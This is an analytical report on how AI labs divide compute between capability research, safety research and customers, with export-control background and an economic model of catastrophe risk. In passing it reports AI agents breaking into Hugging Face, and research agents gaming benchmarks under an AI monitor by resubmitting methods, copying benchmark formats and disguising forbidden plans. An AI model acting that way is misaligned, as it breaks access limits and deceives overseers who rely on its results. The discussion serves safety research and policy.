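Nvidia's main argument for exports was that Chinese developers would become dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that they already depend on it, as the smuggling shows, and that China is building its own chip industry anyway. Epoch AI's estimates give another reason for doubt, because if memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, H200s sold to China would mostly add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it. Nvidia's argument may be stronger for the 2030s, when Huawei could have enough chips to sell and would benefit if Chinese programmers had already switched to its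 software.

Nvidia has said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its chip-tracking software, and has signaled that it might accept limits on exports (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

Supporters of controls have commercial interests too. OpenAI reportedly backs the bills in Congress, and cheap Chinese models compete with its products. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the US labs have both real safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). The labs' motives are a reason to check their evidence, but they didn't produce the estimates of Huawei's output.

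Chinese retaliation is a more serious risk. China dominates the supply of some minerals used in chips and military equipment. In late November it extended a suspension of its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which kept a trade truce in place. But its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington enforced the new rule. President Trump said the disagreement within his administration was between an official who wants to be friendly with China and one who wants "a blowup" (The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*). The controls help the US lead most if officials enforce them strictly, but strict enforcement is also most likely to make China retaliate.

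### Paying for experiments that companies won't run

Governments could also use compute to learn things about AI that companies have no commercial reason to find out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed government data centers, cut off from outside networks, for training runs with "no obvious commercial value". Researchers there could train models to behave badly and study how they do it. They could also build models that are less efficient but easier to understand, which companies have little reason to pay for, and train models far more powerful than companies could afford, to get early warning of what such systems can do.

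That early warning would now cost far more than the foundation expected in 2023, when it thought several billion dollars would be enough and put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million. If the largest training runs have kept growing about fourfold a year since Grok 3, they are now more than ten times its size, or around $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. A run ten times larger than that would need about 8 million H100e for 100 days. That is more than all five main labs combined had at the end of 2025, and renting it would cost about $34 billion at OpenAI's 2025 prices. The chips would have to come from other users, and the project would be building a more capable AI than any company had. The foundation accepts that this could accidentally produce a superintelligence, but argues that it's better to find out under controlled conditions. Anyone who doubts the controls would hold has good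 reason to oppose such a run.

Experiments behind the frontier are far cheaper. At the same prices, $1 billion would rent about 230,000 H100e for 100 days, enough for a training run about four times the size of Grok 3's. That is 20 percent of what the Genesis agencies have committed, and more than 20 times the capacity of Lux. Rents have risen since 2025, so $1 billion would now rent somewhat less, but it would still pay for dozens of smaller experiments. Researchers would probably learn more from these than from a single large one.

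Such experiments could be useful even without the most powerful models, because dangerous behavior has already appeared in existing ones, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. To study behavior like this, outside researchers would need access to the models and records of what happened, as well as chips. A government that bought compute without that access would first have to train its own models and hire people who know how, most of whom work at the labs.

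Governments therefore have the strongest case for funding expensive experiments on models that companies have already built, or on deliberately flawed models of similar or lower capability. Renting computing power would let this work start before a new public data center was ready. The work would cost more than grants the size of the Alignment Project's can cover, but no more than technology companies' capital spending over a few hours.

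## What counts as safety compute, and how much there is

The labs can give safety researchers far more computing power than public programs do. In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for how much it gives them. Such figures depend on what a company counts as safety research.

### Drawing the line

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit the compute used to improve AI. The definition has to meet three requirements. First, cutting the compute spent on "capabilities activities" must slow AI progress substantially. Second, the cut must still slow progress substantially when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the limit. Third, reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it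 helps capabilities.

The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield exempt some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", because they want labs to be able to spend their remaining compute on safety and people outside the labs to have access to the models. That access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield would drop one or both of these exemptions if they proved too hard to judge.

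They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted. Suppose a lab may use 25 percent of its compute for capability research. If it passes off another 10 percent as safety work, its real capability research is 40 percent above the limit. If the rule instead counts safety work that uses 3 percent of the lab's compute as capability research, the lab has 22 percent left for real capability research, and AI progress is a little slower than intended.

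The second mistake also has a downside. A lab close to its limit would have to choose between the misclassified safety work and its next model, and would probably drop the safety work. It might also choose projects that are easy to label as safety over projects that would make its models safer. Preferring the second mistake makes sense for a limit meant to slow AI down, but less sense for measuring how much a lab does for safety. Westover and Sheffield don't claim that their categories accurately measure what improves capabilities.

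They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. A project that uses 100 H100e takes up 0.005 percent of a fleet of two million, so counting it as safety or capability research barely changes the split. Most disagreements about classification would concern a few large projects.

Dean and Larsen, whose plan for compute reports came out on the same day, draw a similar line, but Larsen had commented on drafts of the other proposal, so the agreement isn't independent. Their plan counts compute as capability research if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. But it defines exempt research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, and exempt internal inference as having no "significant" ones, so a project with a small effect could be counted either way. Dean and Larsen think the exact wording matters little as long as labs can't use exempt compute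 for work that greatly helps capabilities. That may be true of the total, but someone still has to decide how to classify each large project.

### Hard cases

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for example to find out whether it is deceiving its users. They might also discover why a model loses track of long calculations. If the training team used that finding to improve the next model, the project would count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's rule, but nobody could have been sure of that while it was running. At that stage, a lab can only classify the work by its likely use. A study of how to detect deception could be exempt, while a study of why models make arithmetic mistakes should count as capability research, whichever team does it.

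Training a model to be honest is harder to classify, because a model that admits when it doesn't know something is both safer and a better product. If a lab tests a training method on an old model to see whether it reduces deception, the work could qualify as a narrow safety activity. Once the lab uses the method on its next flagship model, the work becomes part of training a more capable AI, which Dean and Larsen count as capability research.

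The more a lab builds safety into ordinary training, the less of its safety work its reported safety share would include. OpenAI, for example, says that since the Hugging Face incident it has "moved safety work deeper into the model lifecycle" and now requires stronger evidence that its models behave as intended.

Running misuse classifiers on customers' traffic doesn't make the lab's models more capable, but it isn't research either. In Dean and Larsen's sample report, the classifiers take as much compute as exempt research, so adding the two would double the lab's apparent safety effort. Classifier compute also grows with the number of customers, so a lab that counted it could report a rising safety share just because its business was growing. Research on better classifiers, however, could reasonably count as safety research.

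Dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do things such as break into computers, are harder to exempt than they look. Running them mostly takes inference and doesn't improve the model, but labs can also use them to build more capable models. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can score automatically, and many hacking tests qualify, so a lab can train a model on the tasks or on its attempts at them. Researchers can also use the same test to decide whether a model is safe to release or to find out which of two training methods produces the model that is better at hacking.

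A workable rule would exempt a test only if its tasks and results stay out of training and researchers don't use the scores to choose between methods. The records that Dean and Larsen propose would show whether inference output feeds into training, but they would show less about how researchers used a score.

AI agents complicate all of these cases because the same agents can work on safety and on capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human effort. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. One researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). To classify this much inference, a lab has to link each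 agent to the project it was working on, because knowing which model ran isn't enough.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

On 17 September, Anthropic published an estimate that 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to follow: how compute is divided, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The Argentine news site Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work.

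The figure leaves out the compute that serves customers. If training, research and internal use took 66 percent of Anthropic's computing power, the minimum that Tom's Hardware estimated for their share of its compute spending, safety research received about

$$0.66 \times 0.06 \approx 4\%$$

of all Anthropic's compute. This is close to the 4 and 5 percent that Dean and Larsen and Gan used as examples. The true share is higher if research took more than 66 percent, and lower if some of the internal use wasn't AI research.

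Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its fleet was growing fourfold a year, it had about 2.5 million by mid-July 2026 and was using about 100,000 of them for safety research. The safety share was roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2023, and more than 40 times what the UK's Alignment Project could rent for a year with its entire fund.

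Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, which news outlets interpret in two ways. Infobae and the Israeli business newspaper Globes report that 12 percent of the compute for AI-led research and development went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-led work made up 12 percent of all research and development compute. The first interpretation seems more likely because it better fits a measurement meant to show how much compute goes to safety, and because Globes published it the day after Anthropic's post, while EconoTimes wrote more than five weeks later.

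If the first explanation is right, AI-led work used at most half of Anthropic's research and development compute, because 12 percent of half the total would account for all of the 6 percent that went to safety. Safety would also have received a larger share of the compute for AI-led research than of the rest, perhaps because agents can take over safety experiments more easily than other experiments. If EconoTimes is right, we can't infer anything about safety from the 12 percent figure.

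Both figures cover only one week, so a large training run that started or finished that week could have changed them noticeably. The week ended before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in and employees published their open letter. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the labs coordinate on pacing. It made the estimates itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like these.

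Anthropic's share gives a very rough idea of the total. If all five main frontier labs had used 4 percent of their compute for safety research at the end of 2025, that would have been about 245,000 H100e, or 1.5 to 2 percent of the AI compute running worldwide. The other labs could be using much less or somewhat more.

### What OpenAI moved after July

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety. The pause covered only part of its research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

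The Next Web's article on OpenAI's chief scientist says the company's compute "moved rather than stopped". Some of it may have moved to other capability research. The article also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. These could have been small experiments, and some may have been for safety, but the high number doesn't suggest that OpenAI's researchers were short of chips during the slowdown.

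OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. That percentage applies only to the covered work, not to all of the company's compute. If that work used 30 percent of OpenAI's research compute, monitoring would add 6 percent to the research total. That would be about as large, relative to research compute, as everything Anthropic counted as safety in July.

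Monitoring doesn't make models more capable, so it isn't capability research. But if it counted as safety research, a lab could raise its safety share by doing more research risky enough to need monitoring. Reporting monitoring compute separately, or counting it with the compute for the work it checks, would be better. Dean and Larsen's records would allow both, because they would link each monitoring job to the work it checks.

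### The promise of 20 percent

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured, spread over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount.

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Kahn's sources said managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people that month. The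 company didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

One source said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The source gave three possible interpretations, and the table shows what each would have meant if OpenAI had secured 103,000 H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet at the end of 2023. An H100e-year is the work one H100e does in a year.

| Interpretation | Compute for the team | Total over four years |
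|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 21,000 H100e | 82,000 H100e-years |
| 5% in each of four years | 5,000 H100e | 21,000 H100e-years |
| 1–2% for three years, then the rest | 1,000–2,000 H100e, then 14,000–18,000 | 21,000 H100e-years |

Under the most generous interpretation, the team would get four times as much compute as under the others. Under the last one, OpenAI could have given the team 1 percent until it disbanded the team and still claimed to be on schedule. The refused requests make it hard to believe that OpenAI was seriously trying to keep the promise, but outsiders would have had no clear way to show from the wording alone that OpenAI had broken it.

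Even the most generous interpretation gives only 21,000 H100e, about a fifth of what 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute seems to have provided in July 2026.

### A third of research budgets

In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Unlike the amount OpenAI pledged, this amount would grow with the company's research budget. Research budgets pay for salaries and data as well as chips, so a company could meet the target by hiring many more safety researchers without giving them a third of its research compute.

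If it did apply to compute, the amounts would be large. If research took half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, a third of that half would have been 290,000 H100e, or 17 percent of the whole fleet. For Anthropic in July 2026, a third would be about 550,000 H100e, five to six times what it seems to have given safety research.

### How much a share reveals

Anthropic defends its low figure by saying that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, Infobae reports. This defense is reasonable, because researchers who work on theory or study small models might need only 3 percent of the compute, and most of a 30 percent share would then sit idle.

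The defense holds only if safety researchers aren't asking for more compute. Safety researchers at OpenAI were asking for more in 2023 and 2024, and a published figure for safety's share of compute wouldn't have shown that. Labs could also report how much compute their safety and capability teams requested and how much they received. Researchers might ask for less if they expected a refusal, or for more if they knew the figures would become public. Still, it would be a warning sign if safety teams received a much smaller fraction of what they requested than capability teams did.

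The safety share of compute can also rise without any additional safety research. Suppose a lab gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety and 94 percent to capabilities. If it moves 5 percentage points from capabilities to safety, the safety share becomes 11 percent and safety compute nearly doubles. If it instead leaves half of its capability compute idle, safety's share of the compute in use also becomes $6 / (6 + 47) \approx 11\%$, but safety compute stays the same. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by including idle compute in the total.

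How labs count mixed work can matter just as much. If half of a lab's safety research also improves its models, the lab could report 6 percent under a loose definition and 3 percent under the stricter one. Two labs doing identical work could publish very different figures. Until labs share a definition, changes within one lab will be easier to interpret than differences between labs, as long as that lab doesn't change how it counts. If labs also published the amount of compute in H100e-hours, readers could tell whether the safety share rose because safety research grew or because capability research shrank.

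## How research speed responds to compute

A lab that halves the compute for its capability research probably won't halve the speed of that research. Its researchers can drop the least promising experiments first, and some of their work never needed many chips. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in research speed for a one percent change in compute. Gan uses it in a formula for the pace of capability research:

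$$\text{pace} = \text{productivity} \times (\text{share} \times \text{stock})^{\varepsilon}$$

The compute that capability research gets is its share times the stock, and the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is how strongly research speed responds to that compute. Productivity mainly reflects how much the lab's own AI models help with the research. Speed would be proportional to compute if $\varepsilon$ were 1 and unaffected by it if $\varepsilon$ were 0. Gan assumes 1/2, so halving the compute reduces speed to $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 71 percent, of what it was.

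Gan applies this to a stretch of AI progress that would take 18 months at full speed. The table adds two other elasticities, worked out the same way:

| Elasticity | Speed after halving compute | Cut in compute that would halve speed | Delay if the stock doubles every six months | Delay if the stock stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 90% | 2.9 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.5 | 71% | 75% | 4.1 months | 7.5 months |
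| 0.8 | 57% | 58% | 5.1 months | 13.3 months |

Compute growth shortens the delay because the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. It also makes the delay less sensitive to the elasticity. Assuming an elasticity of 0.3 rather than 0.8 changes the delay by about two months if compute keeps doubling and by nine months if it stays constant.

### What the labs' spending suggests

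The labs evidently think experiments are worth a lot of compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model's run separately, and for GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The $5 billion is also uncertain, since it comes from documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

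Two Chinese companies disclosed similar patterns when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 23 percent of that spending for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai. Experiments take a somewhat smaller share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a long training run. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI was on track to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

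How a company divides its spending between compute and staff gives a rough estimate of the elasticity of research effort to compute. A company that minimizes its costs will move money between chips and staff until an extra dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves at most two-thirds for compute.

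That would put the elasticity at up to 0.67, if twice the effort produced twice the progress. Doubling effort usually produces less, because teams duplicate one another's work. If doubling both staff and compute made research only 70 percent faster, the elasticity to compute would be about 0.5. This supports Gan's assumption only a little, because spending reflects managers' beliefs about the value of compute, which may be wrong, and the pay estimate dates from 2024, before AI agents did much of the research work.

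A cut in compute also immediately makes the lab's next training run smaller or slower, whatever its effect on the discovery of better methods. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that training runs grow at least fourfold a year. Together, these increase a model's effective training compute about 12-fold a year. At that rate, halving a training run causes a one-time delay of a little over three months.

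### Can researchers replace compute?

If clever people can make up for missing chips, even a deep cut in compute will slow research only moderately. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. They estimated

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{employees}}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wages}}{\text{price of compute}}\right)$$

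Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labs can replace one input with the other. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of either holds back research however much of the other the lab has.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and researchers, which means the two are good substitutes. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. Those experiments became more expensive over the decade, even though each calculation became much cheaper. The estimate in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that near-frontier experiments and researchers can hardly replace each other.

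The two answers imply very different losses when compute is cut. If compute and researchers start out equally important, halving compute leaves 73 percent of research effort if $\sigma$ is 2.58, but only 50 percent if neither can replace the other. After a 90 percent cut, the figures are 46 percent and 10 percent. The 50 and 10 percent figures assume that the lab's largest training runs stay the same size. If the lab shrank those runs too, each near-frontier experiment would need less compute and researchers could run more of them, though they'd be working on weaker models.

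I wouldn't choose between the estimates on this evidence, which consists of 27 yearly observations of four companies.

The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. A wrong ratio has little effect on the result if it stays constant, but the assumption matters more in the second version. Holding training compute fixed there also fixes research compute, so the result depends entirely on changes in headcount.

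Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and suggest better ways to measure how compute affects research speed. A lab could randomly give some teams more compute and others more staff. An easier option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. If the typical answer for twice the compute were 41 percent faster, the elasticity would be 0.5.

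A newer benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures how much compute good judgment can save. In it, 20 AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research problems, with up to 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. The model or person chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

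Such a model may not make up for losing half a lab's chips. Each attempt used a single chip, and the model saved time by needing fewer rounds of experiments. A lab with half as many chips can still run as many rounds, but with fewer experiments in each. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that needing fewer rounds is not interchangeable with needing fewer experiments per round. They also chose problems with quick, clear feedback, and these probably suit AI models better than much of the work at a frontier lab does.

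### When AI speeds up its own development

The productivity term in Gan's formula rises as labs use better models for research. If it rises fast enough, progress accelerates even when compute and staff stay constant, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. A cap on compute would then delay progress but not stop it from accelerating.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its models made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when they made little measurable difference, so the gain per point is

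$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4 percent. The effect per point is below the threshold either way, but it seems to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

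Compute might still hold research back. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that past estimates of the returns to research come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some improvements credited to better methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, pay off mainly at large scale. With limited compute, research would therefore bring smaller returns than those estimates suggest. But researchers would also have more reason to learn from small experiments or pursue methods that need fewer experiments.

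An elasticity of 0.5 is a reasonable central guess for capability research, but the evidence doesn't exclude 0.3 or 0.8.

### What compute buys in safety research

For safety research, Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because a lab learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Doubling that compute therefore speeds up learning by

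$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 21\%$$

Quadrupling it gives 50 percent. These are assumptions, and the true response surely differs between kinds of safety work.

The most direct evidence comes from a study in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, and write a short paper about it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and sent the model to a separate program for scoring.

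The score was the share of the gap between the original model's behavior and perfect behavior that training closed. It was averaged over three to five benchmarks in a way that penalized neglecting any of them. Methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions didn't count. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

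Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit a finished idea without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods for each failure and keep the best. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and a fairer test would let the researchers run experiments too.

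The study used little compute. Training all 1,601 methods for half an hour each takes about 800 chip-hours, or roughly $1,400 at the price OpenAI paid in 2025. The 100,000 or so H100e that Anthropic seems to have used for safety research in July could do this training in about half a minute. Testing the models and running the agents cost extra. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one human researcher would earn in eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

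For this kind of work, a large lab is short of benchmarks and good questions long before it is short of chips. Other safety work has different limits:

| Safety work | Main limit | What extra compute would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing failures that benchmarks already measure | Good benchmarks | Let agents test more methods, with diminishing returns |
| Finding and measuring new failures | People and ideas | Help test a proposed benchmark |
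| Studying failures that appear over days of agent work | Compute and calendar time | Allow more long runs at once, without shortening each one |
| Experiments on frontier models | Compute, and for outsiders access to the models | Help a great deal once researchers have access |
| Theory | People and ideas | Help little unless AI can do the theory |
| Learning from models in use | Calendar time and access to records | Speed up the analysis, but not the arrival of new cases |

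The refused requests of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggest that experiments on large models can run short of compute even inside a lab.

### Will AI researchers turn compute into safety?

AI agents might remove the shortage of researchers. If agents can do safety research and a lab can run as many as its chips allow, moving compute to safety should produce safety progress almost directly.

Chen and colleagues show that agents can already do some of this research well. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so they may not need much guidance once the goal is clear. People still chose the failures and the benchmarks, which mattered because when agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalize.

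Running more agents would probably bring diminishing returns. The agents tended to converge on one approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so another hundred agents might mostly have tried variations on the same idea. Work that only people can do would also become a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, which makes extra AI work less valuable while some tasks still need humans. In safety research, those tasks may include deciding what to measure and whether to believe the answer.

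Checking the results is the weakest part of the argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that important alignment tasks have no clear test of success, and that people and AI agents could miss the same systematic errors. A lab might then become confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't, even if the agents were honest and trying to help.

Benchmarks avoid some of this problem, but agents can game them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best. But the main check was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, as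 more capable agents might.

The fixes also have to work on models more capable than the agents that develop them. In an early test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a simulated behavior audit, and the released model scored 72 percent. That is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

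Even if all of this works, the same agents can also do capability research, where feedback is often quicker and clearer. Chen and colleagues expect that this difference in feedback could make alignment improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may take days of agent work to observe. A lab that gave both kinds of research better agents could widen the gap between capability and alignment unless it also changed how it divided its compute.

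## Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

A lab that wants to give safety research a larger share of its compute has to take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service now, and taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models. Gan built an economic model to find which choice reduces the risk of catastrophe more for each unit of service that customers lose.

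### One lab, 18 months

The model follows a single lab through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab's compute doubles every six months, with 50 percent going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

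At any moment, the danger per month is

$$(h + k \times \text{pace}) \times e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the monthly danger of having a model of the current capability in use. Each unit of capability gained adds a danger $k$, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. $S$ is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Slower research means more months at each capability level, so the danger from $h$ lasts longer. The danger from $k$ depends only on how much capability the lab gains, however long that takes. Slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most capable models arrive.

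Gan measures knowledge by how much it protects, so that adding $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the stock halves all later danger. With 5 percent of its compute in safety research, the lab adds 0.086 a month, so a year of work reduces later danger to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. If $H$ is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Gan assumes this probability is 75 percent at full speed, which makes $H$ about 1.39. He splits $H$ equally between the two kinds of danger and assigns three quarters of it to the second half of the capability gains, which happens in just the last three months.

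A regulator then divides the compute to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No capability level can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

### Doubling the safety share

Suppose the lab raises its safety share from 5 to 10 percent. Gan doesn't report this case, but his equations give these results:

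| | Customers give up 5 points | Capability research gives up 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for customers during the takeoff period | 11% lower | Unchanged |
| Speed of capability research, other things equal | Unchanged | 5% lower |
| End of the takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 18.6 |
| Services lost if customers can't use the compute freed at the end | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Services lost if customers can use all of it | 5.7% | 10.8% |
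| Probability of catastrophe | 65% | 63% |

Gan values services at the square root of the compute that customers get times the quality of the model, so an 11 percent cut in that compute reduces the value by only about 6 percent. Research speed is also proportional to the square root of research compute, so a 10 percent cut slows research by 5 percent.

Safety research gets the same amount of extra compute whether it comes from customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research lowers the risk slightly more, because the resulting delay of about 18 days gives knowledge more time to accumulate.

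The main difference is what customers lose. Gan assumes that once the takeoff period ends, the lab no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and every day of delay postpones the jump. If they can't use any of it, finishing earlier brings them a better model but no extra compute. In that case, delay harms them much less, and it is slightly better to take compute for safety from capability research.

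### The 63.5 percent threshold

Gan makes the comparison at the point where customers have already given up as much compute as the cap allows. Capability research still has 50 percent of compute, customers have 35.2 percent and safety has 14.8 percent. If customers could use all the freed compute, taking another percentage point from them would remove 0.084 of cumulative danger per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking a point from research. If they couldn't use any of it, taking a point from research would remove 0.111.

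The two sources are equally good if customers would have 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff period. If they would have more, the lab should take the next point from customers, and if they would have less, it should take it from capability research. The threshold moves a long way when Gan changes some of his assumptions:

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97% |
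| Capability research starts with 35% | 47% |
| Elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.3 | 98% |
| Elasticity is 1 | 41% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |
| Services are worth the fourth root of compute times quality | 240% |
| Customers can lose up to 34.5% of services | 107% |

Safety research keeps 5 percent of compute after the takeoff period, so customers can never have more than 95 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, capability research is the better source of compute, no matter how much customers could use.

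Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research delays it less if it already has a lot of compute, or if its speed depends only weakly on compute. If most safety learning needs only time, delay helps a lot and extra chips help little. But if safety research is unproductive, the lab learns too little in the extra time to make up for using dangerous models for longer. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking compute from capability research removes less danger than taking it from customers.

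A higher cap on lost services raises the threshold because the more compute customers give up, the more they value each remaining unit. The threshold stays near 60 percent whether the takeoff period lasts 9 months or 36, and the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed doesn't affect it.

### What the labs' accounts imply

Gan finds that capability research should give up the compute in every case if it has more than 64 percent of a lab's total. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to everything else. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should free up compute for extra safety research by slowing its capability work.

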